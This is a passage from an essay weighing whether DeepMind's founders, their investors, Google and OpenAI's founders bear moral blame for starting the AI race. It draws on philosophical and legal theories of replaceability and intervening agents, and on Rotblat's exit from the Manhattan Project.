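Even if DeepMind's founders helped cause the race, it might have come without them. By the time Google bought the company, several large firms were already paying large sums for neural network researchers, and the chatbots they now compete over owe little to DeepMind's work on games. If someone else would have started much the same race at about the same time, the founders would not have made the world safer by staying out, which would undermine the fourth premise of the case for blame.

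### Google Brain and the auction of Hinton's company

Google started its own neural network project in 2011, a few months after DeepMind began, and nothing suggests that DeepMind prompted it. Early that year Jeff Dean, one of Google's leading engineers, ran into the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng at Google. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Google Brain*, Ng told him about an internal experiment called Project Marvin. Dean joined it in the time Google gave engineers for their own projects, and it grew into Google Brain.

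In *A decade in deep learning, and what's next*, Dean and Croak describe Dean's undergraduate work on neural networks in 1990, when he thought that 32 times as much computing power would be enough to make them impressive. They turned out to need about a million times as much. This need for more computing power is one of the better arguments that a race was coming anyway. If slow computers were the main obstacle, neural networks were likely to start working in the early 2010s whoever was studying them, because chips were getting faster for reasons unrelated to DeepMind. In 2012 Google Brain published a system that had learned to recognise cats from millions of frames of YouTube video.

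The same year, Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per picture, their program missed the right answer about 15% of the time, and the runner-up missed it about 26%. Large companies now wanted to hire Hinton, who had spent three decades in what The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) calls an unglamorous subfield.

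That December the three men auctioned their new company, DNNresearch, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind sent bids by email. After each new bid the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million, according to Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026). DeepMind could not match the others' cash, so it offered its own shares, which may explain how it could bid $10 million after raising only about $12 million. It soon dropped out. The other three kept bidding until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million. After thinking about it overnight, he chose Google, because by then he cared more about where he and his students would work than about the price. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the sale in March.

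The auction would have gone much the same way without DeepMind, since three far richer companies kept bidding after it dropped out. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had also tempted Hinton with the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's.

Other companies were hiring too. In a blog post written when Google bought DeepMind, Braun (2014) mentioned a new Amazon research lab that was attracting senior machine learning researchers, but noted that nobody had yet invested in the field at the price Google was paying for DeepMind. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reported that large technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. Some of that rise may have been a response to the DeepMind sale, so the auction is better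 evidence. Companies would clearly have competed for AI researchers without DeepMind.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The companies now compete mainly over language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Earlier networks processed a passage one word at a time and tended to lose information from its beginning. In 2017 researchers at Google published a design called the transformer, which compares each word directly with the others. It also lets training run on many chips at once, which made much larger models practical.

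Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, immediately saw the transformer's value. According to Huxiu, he stopped OpenAI's existing line of work and switched to transformers, which led to the GPT series. OpenAI then found that its models got better as it made them larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

DeepMind was slow to follow OpenAI into large language models. Hassabis doubted that a system could reach AGI through language alone, without some connection to the world that words describe, and he had more faith in reinforcement learning. In autumn 2019, a researcher who had just moved from OpenAI to DeepMind wanted to warn him that OpenAI was building a model ten times the size of its last one. The researcher could not reveal this, so sent him a previously published article called "Language Is Enough" instead. DeepMind began its own large language model in 2020 with a target of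 64 billion parameters, and OpenAI soon announced one nearly three times that size.

So most of the technical work that led to today's race came from Google Brain and OpenAI. DeepMind's speciality, reinforcement learning, mattered at the end, when OpenAI turned GPT into a usable chatbot partly by rewarding it for answers that people rated highly. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, had published an early version of this technique together in 2017. But OpenAI had its own experts in reinforcement learning and could probably have managed without DeepMind's help.

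A weakness of this argument is that it assumes OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind, when OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the transformer, but Huxiu reports that Google at first used it mainly for translation and did not recognise how general it was. Google had also published the design for anyone to use. Hinton asked Dean in 2025 whether Google regretted that, and Dean said no (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). Because the design was public, another company could have done what OpenAI did, but only if it had wanted to.

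### AGI as a company's goal

Most companies that hired neural network researchers in 2012 wanted better products. Fortune (2016) reported that Google Brain had by then worked on more than a thousand deep learning projects, which improved services such as YouTube, translation and photo search. Dean and Croak's history of Google's first decade in deep learning covers speech recognition, maps, flood forecasts and medical scans, and never mentions AGI. The history is a company blog post meant to show the work's usefulness, so the omission proves little by itself, but it fits with how Google used the transformer.

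A contest over products is less dangerous than a race to AGI. Two companies competing to sell photo-sorting software may both release programs that make mistakes, but neither expects the winner to control the future, and the company that comes second can still sell its product. In the race model's terms, the prize for finishing first and the enmity are both small. DeepMind introduced a much larger prize when it became the first well-funded company to say it meant to build AGI, a goal OpenAI's founders also adopted.

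DeepMind did not originate the idea of AGI, and others might have funded it once neural networks began to work. But in 2010 few people could have done so. Mallaby said in Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'* that all the world's strong believers in AI could have fit into one conference in San Francisco at the time. Removing the best organised group from so small a community might have made a real difference, at least for several years.

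### AlphaGo

DeepMind's best-known early success came in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to check them all, since the first player can choose among 361 points and the second among 360. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and improved the networks by playing against itself. In the second game, which it won, it made a move so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake.

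DeepMind wanted the match to draw more attention than IBM got in 1997 when its computer beat the world chess champion, so it offered a $1 million prize and invited as many journalists as it could. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the match was the moment AI went from "total nerd obscurity to being somewhat notorious".

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, because OpenAI had launched three months earlier. But AlphaGo probably made OpenAI's backers more anxious. DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and Musk wrote his emails about the need for urgency the following month. The Lee Sedol match also showed executives and governments with no interest in technical papers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Few people without a background in the field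 would have drawn that conclusion from ImageNet.

AlphaGo was a poor guide to building AGI. It could only play Go, and the language models that came later took a different route. A rival that copied AlphaGo's methods would have fallen behind one that worked on text. DeepMind's publicity therefore added to the sense of urgency more than it helped competitors technically. But urgency turns separate projects into a race, and DeepMind could have published the result in a journal without arranging a televised contest.

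### Was the race inevitable?

Mallaby appeared on a TechStuff podcast episode titled *How Google DeepMind Accidentally Started the AI Race*. But he leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, according to Peter McCluskey's LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, though McCluskey is not convinced that it was.

The disagreement is partly about China. McCluskey objects to the claim in Mallaby's book that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies, though he is unsure whether this is Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. He argues that such rivalry does not rule out restraint, because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now have signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. He also notes that in Mallaby's own account, Musk and Altman triggered the race for reasons unrelated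 to China.

His second point is the stronger one. OpenAI's founders were writing to each other about Google and DeepMind in 2015, while Mallaby himself dates the "China shock", when Americans realised that China would build very good models, to early 2025. China therefore can't explain why the race began, though it may help to explain why it is hard to stop now. The comparison with nuclear treaties is less helpful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came more than two decades after the first bombs, when five countries already had them, so it is evidence that governments can restrain a race but not that anyone could have prevented one.

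Mallaby's interviews suggest that he and McCluskey agree more than the review implies. Mallaby has called for an AI version of the 1968 treaty, and in The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* he said the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to that treaty only six years after the Cuban missile crisis. He also told Faster, Please! that individuals had a good deal of freedom until 2022, when Hassabis could still choose to put DeepMind's effort into protein folding. After ChatGPT became popular, he said, everyone had to build a competitor. If he is right, the race became hard to escape about twelve years after DeepMind was founded, and the founders made their 2010 and 2014 decisions while individual choices still mattered.

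Even the release of ChatGPT depended on one person's decision. Google and DeepMind both had chatbots in 2022 and were holding them back, partly because earlier ones had embarrassed their makers. Sutskever and others at OpenAI also wanted to be careful. Then OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and Altman gave his staff five days to get ChatGPT ready, according to Huxiu. McCluskey says the rumour was false. Since several companies had similar systems, one of them would surely have released a chatbot, though perhaps a year or two later and with less haste.

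"Inevitable" can mean that some race would have come eventually, or that it would have come when it did. The first claim is very plausible. Computers were getting faster, at least four companies wanted the same few researchers, and Google had published the transformer. Scientists' curiosity would also have been hard to restrain. Hinton expected governments to misuse his research, but he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he continued it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

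The second claim is much weaker. OpenAI would probably not have started when it did without DeepMind, so large language models would probably have reached the public later. Nobody can say how much later. The gap may have been small, because chips got faster every year, which made it easier for some other company to notice what scaling could do. But a few years would have mattered to people trying to make AI safe, whose field was tiny in 2015. A later race might also have been faster, because whoever began it would have had better chips from the start and could have passed quickly through stages that took OpenAI years. This reasonable worry reduces the value of delay but doesn't eliminate it.

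### Whether safety-aware founders made the field more careful

Defenders of the founders can accept that DeepMind made the race start sooner and still argue that the company improved the field. If AGI was coming anyway, they say, it might have come from a hedge fund or a technology company whose managers had never thought about losing control of it. Instead, the first companies to pursue it seriously had leaders who worried about losing control. Mallaby notes that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity.

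This is compatible with the claim that someone else would have started a race, as long as the founders argue that others would have been worse pioneers. If others would have acted just as the founders did, the founders can't take credit for acting better.

The comparison with Facebook, now Meta, supports them somewhat. Zuckerberg dismissed fears of dangerous AI, and his company has released powerful models that anyone can download and modify. Mallaby thinks this is reckless, because nobody can withdraw such a model once criminals start using it. Google Brain is a second comparison. Dean and Croak describe work on fairness from 2016 onwards, work on privacy, and caution about face recognition, so Google would have paid attention to some harms even without DeepMind. They don't mention the risk of an AI system escaping its makers' control, which was Legg's main concern and became a research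 subject at DeepMind.

DeepMind was also slower than OpenAI to release its chatbot, and Hassabis has asked governments to intervene. In 2023 he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, that Britain host an international conference on AI safety. Sunak held it at Bletchley Park that November, with Chinese delegates present. A DeepMind scientist later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute. But Mallaby says the meeting decided little and the focus of later meetings shifted from governing AI to speeding it up.

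The founders' later conduct is harder to reconcile with the defence. Five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He welcomed DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, and later took pride in faster releases and defended the end of Google's weapons pledge. OpenAI, whose founders had promised to be more responsible than Google, rushed out a chatbot because it feared being beaten by a company founded partly for safety.

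Mallaby explains this pattern by arguing that the world is no safer if two laboratories are safe and eight are not, so the head of a single laboratory has little power to deliver safety. Companies that are behind may even have an incentive to offer a less restricted product to stand out. Hassabis seems to agree. He once believed that a single laboratory could ensure safety all the way to AGI, but now thinks only governments can, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. That change of mind may be sensible, but it weakens the defence considerably, because the case for having careful people in the lead was that their care would make a difference.

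The evidence suggests that safety-aware leaders made the field somewhat more careful, mostly while competition was weak. They funded safety research that other companies might not have, and they made the subject respectable. Once a close race began, they behaved much more like ordinary competitors. The research may still prove very valuable, but a defender of these leaders can't count on their caution in the final stages of a race, when it would matter most.

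### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if a race was likely without DeepMind, it is a separate question whether that excuses the founders. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined people who defend work they admit is harmful, such as developing weapons, by saying that their refusal would make little difference because someone else would do it. Ethicists call this claim replaceability.

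Glover cared a great deal about consequences and did not dismiss the excuse outright. If a scientist turns down a weapons job and an equally able one takes it, the refusal may not have saved anybody. But he thought people accept such excuses too easily, particularly when many of them each do a little harm. In his best-known example, a hundred hungry bandits find a hundred villagers, each with a lunch of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one lunch. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody will notice the loss of one bean. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

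Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, took up the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, although the victim would have lived if neither had fired. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own.

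Now suppose that only one person shoots, while a second stands by as a backup with a loaded gun and would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, as before, but the first shooter alone killed the victim. Parfit's principle fits this case less well, because there is no second shot to combine with the first. Wright's test of causation does fit, because the first shot was a necessary part of what actually killed the victim. Most people would find the first shooter guilty of murder without asking whether anyone else was ready to fire.

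Google Brain and OpenAI also built what the companies now compete over. DeepMind's founders can't excuse themselves by pointing to these rivals, because each developer could say the same about the others and nobody would be responsible. If DeepMind had not existed, some other believer in AGI might have started a similar company in 2013. That possibility doesn't change who founded DeepMind, but it does affect how much better the world would have been if they had not.

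DeepMind and Hassabis also became easier to replace over time. Mallaby has wondered whether Hassabis should have given up AI for a professorship at Princeton, and says it "wouldn't improve matters". That is probably true of recent years, since Google is continuing its AI work now that he no longer runs its laboratory. It was much less true in 2010, when no comparable company was ready to take DeepMind's place. People often use this argument to defend the founding, but it applies only to staying in the race now.

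### How much a small difference can matter

Nobody can usually be certain that someone else would have acted in a founder's place, so the question is one of probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a race was 90% with DeepMind and 70% without it. Founding the company then raised the chance by 20 percentage points, but a defender could still correctly say that the race would probably have happened anyway. Given that the race happened, the chance that it depended on DeepMind is only about 22% (20 divided by 90), assuming that DeepMind's existence could only have made a race more likely.

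But the founders would still have done something very serious. If a race adds five percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, founding DeepMind added one point (0.2 × 5). With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths. Nobody would let a company build a chemical plant with a 1% chance of killing a whole city just because the city might well have been destroyed anyway.

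This kind of reasoning works only if the effect is large enough for people to have some confidence in its direction. If DeepMind had added only 0.001 to the chance of a race, the same calculation would still give 400,000 deaths, but nobody could estimate an effect so small or be sure that it was an increase at all. The link between DeepMind's sale and OpenAI is a reason to think the effect was larger than that.

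The example also shows how much more dangerous a race without DeepMind would have to be for the defence based on careful leaders to hold. With DeepMind, the race contributes 4.5 points of risk (0.9 × 5). If a race without DeepMind would have had more careless leaders and added seven points instead of five, it would contribute 4.9 points (0.7 × 7), and founding DeepMind would have made the world slightly safer. The risks are equal when a race without DeepMind is about 29% more dangerous than one with it, which is not an absurd figure. But if DeepMind also brought the race forward, leaving less time for safety research and raising the danger from five points to six, the race would contribute 5.4 points (0.9 × 6), and founding the company would again have made things worse. The evidence that DeepMind brought the race forward is stronger than the evidence that its leaders stayed cautious once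 the race was close.

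## How blame divides among founders, investors, Google and the rivals

It would be unfair to blame DeepMind's founders for a race that nobody in their position could have foreseen. How much they could have foreseen changed a great deal between the founding and the sale, and other people's choices also helped cause the race.

### What the founders could have foreseen in 2010

People who know how a story ended usually overrate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of readers an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with a different ending. Readers tended to rate the ending they were given as more likely than readers who were given no ending did. So the fairest evidence against the founders is what people wrote before the founders acted.

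A few people had written about an AI race by 2010. Carl Shulman, who later helped devise the race model, gave a paper in 2009 on arms control and the intelligence explosion. That October, Legg predicted that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s. But arms control is a matter for governments, and neither Shulman nor Legg warned that one start-up's success would frighten a rich man into founding another.

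An ordinary observer in 2010 would have expected no imitators, because most experts thought AGI was very remote. Hodson describes Hassabis faltering before he said "AGI" in public that August. He was risking ridicule, and people seldom race to copy an idea they find ridiculous. But the experts' disbelief doesn't fully excuse the founders, who thought the experts were wrong. Suppose they gave DeepMind a 10% chance of spectacular success, and expected a serious imitator 80% of the time if it succeeded and never if it failed. The overall chance of an imitator was then only 8%. But their plan to be careful near the end mattered only if DeepMind succeeded, and in that case they should have expected an imitator.

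A 1967 court ruling helps to show how much care a small risk requires. An engineer on the ship *Wagon Mound* had let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged other ships. The judges accepted that a fire had been unlikely, but they held the ship's operators liable because stopping the leak would have cost nothing and a reasonable engineer would have done it. DeepMind's founders could also have taken an easy precaution in 2010, by deciding what to do if a rival appeared, such as offering to merge with it or to share safety research. Nothing published about their early plans suggests that they did.

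Giving up the company would have been a much greater sacrifice for the founders. Some people may think they should have made it anyway, because even a small chance of a race matters when billions of lives are at stake. But in 2010 the founders could honestly expect their caution to save some of those lives. Their main failure of foresight at the founding was having no plan for a competitor.

### What they could have foreseen by January 2014

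By the time of the sale, Google and Facebook had bid against each other for DeepMind, and Facebook had just opened its own laboratory. People had already discussed online the danger that competing teams would take fewer precautions to get ahead, and *Racing to the Precipice* had described it in a paper three months earlier. Musk had told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, and had tried to raise the money to stop him.

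Musk also tended to tackle problems himself. He had founded SpaceX to compete with established rocket makers, and at Tesla he was competing with the car industry. If he thought Google's control of AI threatened humanity and he could not buy DeepMind, anyone who knew his record might have guessed that he would start his own laboratory.

To be blamed, DeepMind's founders needed only to foresee that selling to Google might provoke someone powerful into competing, not that the competitor would be a non-profit called OpenAI. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in a 1963 case. Workmen had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The Lords ruled in his favour because anyone could have predicted that a child might get burned, even though the explosion itself was unpredictable.

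In the founders' defence, the sale appeared to reduce the number of competitors, and Musk was offered a seat on the ethics board, which might have kept him on their side. But the offer also suggests that somebody had noticed how alarmed he was. Legg had predicted an arms race in 2011, and Hassabis had heard directly from Musk that he objected to Page. If the two never discussed what Musk might do after the sale, they should have, given their own fears. A reasonable person in their position would have thought a new rival was a serious possibility, though not a certainty.

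### When someone else makes the later choice

Musk and Altman chose to found OpenAI, and nobody at DeepMind asked them to. They were intervening agents, people whose free choice came between an earlier act and the harm that followed.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that such a choice can break the causal chain. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire. In their view, a later act breaks the chain when it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person intends the harm.

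OpenAI's founders meet most of these conditions. Nobody forced them to start the laboratory, and they planned it for more than six months. They also knew the danger. In February 2015, three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

But they did not want a catastrophe, and said they were trying to prevent one. Hart and Honoré did not regard an act as fully voluntary if someone did it to escape a danger that another person had created. In the classic case, from 1773, a man called Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a covered market in Somerset. A bystander picked it up and threw it away to protect himself, a second man did the same, and it exploded in the face of a third, who lost an eye. The court held Shepherd responsible, because the first two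 men had only been getting rid of a danger he had created.

If Google's purchase of DeepMind was like the firework, Musk and Altman might say they too were only protecting themselves when they founded OpenAI. But they had months to think, while the men in the market had seconds. Founding OpenAI also didn't remove the danger, since Google kept DeepMind. It added a second one, which they hoped to handle better. So on Hart and Honoré's view, their choice considerably weakens the link between the sale and the race but doesn't clearly break it.

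Hart and Honoré also recognised an exception for people whose job is to guard against someone else's free act. A caretaker who leaves a building unlocked can't blame a burglary entirely on the burglar, because the reason for locking it was to keep burglars out. DeepMind's founders had no such legal duty, but their plan for a single project would fail if a competitor appeared, so they had given themselves the job of keeping competitors out, or at least of not provoking them.

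The American philosopher Michael Zimmerman went further in his 1985 article "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", arguing that someone whose act leads to harm need not be less to blame because another person's free choice came in between. Suppose one man leaves a faulty heater running in an empty house, knowing there is a 30% chance that it will start a fire. Another lends his keys to an acquaintance, knowing there is a 30% chance that the acquaintance will burn the house down. Both knowingly take the same risk, and it is hard to see why the second man should be blamed less because his risk depended on another person's choice. Free choices are often harder to predict than heaters, but any difference in blame would then come from how foreseeable the harm was.

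This account must be incomplete, or anyone could make an innocent act wrong by threatening to respond to it with violence. A woman who leaves a violent husband isn't to blame if he attacks someone else, even if she feared that he would, because she has a right to leave and he has no right to make her responsible for what he does. DeepMind's founders had a legal right to sell their company, but they can't use this defence so easily. They had set out to make AGI safer for everyone, so part of their task was to judge correctly how other people would react. Musk had also told Hassabis about a worry that many people would have thought reasonable, and he had not threatened the founders.

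Zimmerman's view therefore fits the sale better than Hart and Honoré's, which is more useful for deciding who caused the race than who was to blame. The blame on DeepMind's founders depends mainly on how likely a rival seemed when they sold. The rival's founders acted freely, but that reduces the blame only slightly.

### Yudkowsky's charge against OpenAI

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought that a spirit of cooperation had begun to form among people who feared AGI, and that Musk had destroyed it by turning AGI into a contest over who would get it first. He also said that nothing else the people involved had done mattered much compared with this.

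There is some evidence for the cooperation he described. Hassabis and Musk both attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research that month. The two met again in August, when DeepMind's ethics board gathered at SpaceX. OpenAI's launch ended such meetings.

But the cooperation was limited. Nobody had promised to slow down or share results, Facebook was building its own laboratory, and Page and Schmidt had dismissed the risks that Suleyman raised at SpaceX. Yudkowsky isn't a neutral judge, because he had helped Hassabis and Legg find their first large investor, and his own part in DeepMind's story matters less if OpenAI ruined everything.

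Musk's defenders can reply that the sale to Google made it reasonable to start a rival laboratory as a counterweight. By the middle of 2015, Google had more computers than any other company and owned the best-known AGI laboratory, and one of Google's founders thought it acceptable for machines to replace people. The board meant to restrain Google had not met, and Musk had given up on regulation after meeting Obama.

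A second AGI laboratory may well make a catastrophe more likely. Musk and Altman could instead have funded a watchdog, or safety research that did not compete with DeepMind. Musk also agreed to found a rival before attending any meeting of DeepMind's ethics board.

Brockman seems to have wanted something closer to cooperation. In November 2015 he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would join the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Three months later Musk urged everyone to hurry so that DeepMind would not beat them. Yudkowsky exaggerated how much OpenAI destroyed, but he was right that its founders made little effort to cooperate before they chose to compete.

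### Blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming Musk for the AI race need not clear Hassabis, or the reverse, though people who argue about it often talk as though it must. Courts do divide damages so that if a victim is owed £100,000 and one defendant pays £60,000, the other owes only £40,000.

Two people can both be seriously to blame for the same harm, and learning that one behaved worse doesn't reduce the other's blame. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin without checking a patient's allergies, a pharmacist supplies it, also without checking, and the patient dies. If an inquiry later finds that the pharmacist was drunk, the pharmacist looks much worse, but the doctor was no less careless than before.

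Relying on someone else can partly excuse a person. A doctor has some excuse for a mistake if she had good reason to expect the pharmacist to catch it, and DeepMind's founders likewise have some excuse for relying on a contract that Google had signed. The strength of that excuse depends on what they could reasonably expect at the time, and the other party's later bad behavior doesn't settle that. So Musk's admission in July 2026 that founding OpenAI had helped to speed AI up strengthens the case against him, but it doesn't weaken the case against DeepMind's founders.

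### The three founders

Hassabis bears the most responsibility of the three founders. He ran the company, owned more of it than the other two combined, and led the talks with Google. Because he was the person Google most wanted to hire, he was also best placed to hold out for a minority investment or a stronger board. In his favor, he turned down more money from Facebook, and he sincerely thought the research would help people.

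Legg had less power over the sale, but he was a director at the time and had seen the danger of a race more clearly than the other founders, so he is the least able to say he did not foresee what happened. His long work on AGI safety counts in his favour, since it may have reduced the danger.

Of the three founders, Suleyman has the best excuse for starting DeepMind, because he was in his mid-twenties and it isn't clear that he thought AGI could be catastrophic. For the sale, he deserves credit for pressing hardest for the ethics board, and some blame for how weak it was. Unlike Hassabis and Legg, he later helped found a rival AI company, Inflection. The race was already obvious when he did so in 2022, so that decision is harder to excuse than his part in founding DeepMind. Since 2024 he has run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

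Some of the harshest criticism of Hassabis concerns Google's contract with the Pentagon. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an essay on LessWrong, calls him blameworthy for it. The essayist would have accepted that Hassabis had no choice if Pichai had overruled him, though this would have shown that his strategy of steering Google from within was failing. But the essayist rejects his claim that DeepMind's principles have not changed. It is fair to treat these separately, because a person without power can still be honest about having lost it. Any blame he deserves for the contract is for his conduct in 2026 and can't make him more to blame for the race. At most, the contract is evidence of how far a promise about AI could be relied on once he had sold the company.

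### The investors

Founders Fund had more power than the other investors and probably less fear of AGI. According to Huxiu, Thiel did not believe in AGI, so he resembles Martin, the hypothetical founder who saw no danger. But he had more chance than Martin to learn about the danger, because he paid for an annual conference where people discussed it. The fund's refusal to lead the third round also pushed DeepMind towards a sale, but its partners had lost faith in the company, and investors are normally free to stop investing.

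Tallinn understood the danger as well as anyone and invested to gain influence. His 1% stake changed little, and his motive was better than most investors'. He is more open to criticism for repeating the strategy with Anthropic on a much larger scale, after seeing at DeepMind how quickly a board seat could disappear.

Musk is the hardest investor to assess because he took part in almost every stage. His investment alone would deserve little blame, but without it he might have known too little about DeepMind to be frightened by the sale.

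### Page and Google

Page decided to buy DeepMind, although Google could have funded it without taking control. He also accepted the ethics board, which gave Google a duty of its own, so Google shares the blame for the board's failure with the founders.

Page could say that he never shared the founders' fears and so took no risk that he recognised. His confidence is a reason to think he acted sincerely, but it is not much of an excuse. In a 1997 article on moral ignorance, Zimmerman did argue that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. But Page had heard the arguments from Musk many times and rejected them, even though being wrong might kill everyone and nearly everyone else would have objected to machines replacing humanity.

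Google's responsibility grew after the sale. It refused DeepMind the 3-3-3 board and had the final say on how fast its laboratories worked, but it deserves credit for holding back its chatbots until OpenAI released one. Pichai, who inherited DeepMind, is more responsible for how Google has raced since 2022 than for the start of the race.

### OpenAI's founders

Musk and Altman had most of the evidence that DeepMind's founders lacked in 2010. They knew that AGI might be dangerous, that a serious laboratory already existed, and that founding another would mean competing with it. They had also seen people who feared AGI decide to build it themselves, with results that Musk thought disastrous. Google had bought that careful group's laboratory within four years, so Musk and Altman had little reason to expect that theirs would stay as they intended.

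OpenAI's founders have the excuse that the danger looked urgent and they saw no one else acting on it. That may excuse Musk's alarm better than his decision to compete. He and Altman therefore seem more to blame for starting the race than anyone at DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever had less money and power, but OpenAI could hardly have opened without researchers as able as Sutskever, and both men stayed for years as it became more commercial. In their favour, they resisted Musk's attempt to control it.

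### What someone who helped start a race owes

Someone can owe something for a harm without being to blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, and people would think less of him if he drove on. Anyone who helped start the AI race, even innocently, has a stronger reason than other people to help bring it under control.

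The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to have left such a project. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought that only a rival bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In a 1985 essay, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Later in 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He resigned and returned to Britain, the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds.

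Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, which the Americans dropped on Hiroshima eight months later. But he gave up weapons work for medical physics, and in 1957 he helped to start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He also wrote about his mistake. He had started work on the bomb to deter Hitler, but by 1985 he doubted that it would have done so.

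He wrote that many of his colleagues had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives, and others because they feared for their careers. Curiosity is also a plausible part of Hassabis's reason for staying at Google. The LessWrong *Book review* describes a tension in him between a scientist who values knowledge for its own sake and a man who wants a pivotal role in history, and notes that Mallaby never settles whether one person can be both. Either motive would lead him to stay and to say sincerely that he was staying to make AGI safe.

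The comparison isn't entirely fair to Hassabis. Rotblat was one of many scientists at Los Alamos and had no say in how anyone would use the bomb. Hassabis ran one of the few laboratories close to AGI, so he would have given up much more influence by leaving. Governments also listen to him. He suggested the Bletchley Park summit to Sunak while running Google DeepMind, and a former chief executive probably wouldn't have had the same hearing.

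But Rotblat left the bomb project when his reason for working on it stopped being true. Hassabis's reason, that careful people should be near the front, applies as long as there is a less careful rival, and in a race there always is one. Someone who stays in order to have influence should therefore decide beforehand what would make him leave. Turner proposed a test of this sort for people who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and remained at Google after the Pentagon deal. He wrote that they could explain themselves, renounce the pledge or resign, but that silence was not an honest choice. Hassabis did explain himself, saying that nothing had changed.

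Leaving can also bring influence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a few days later. Amodei may already have been planning to do so, but Coxon showed that a little-known researcher could win attention by quitting.

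### Hassabis and the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Hassabis had begun to ask for outside control before then. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. At first, laboratories would voluntarily let the body examine new models for up to 30 days before release. It could later become stricter and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the plan "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

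*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects objections from people who wanted more than the proposal offered. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. Others pointed out that a company might never release its most dangerous model and instead use it only to build the next one. The essayist thought the proposal was good but insufficient, and warned that calls for other people to act could become empty talk.

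By September Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory he might have wanted to slow down, but unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos, he had not left Google. The August announcement of his new post also celebrated the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

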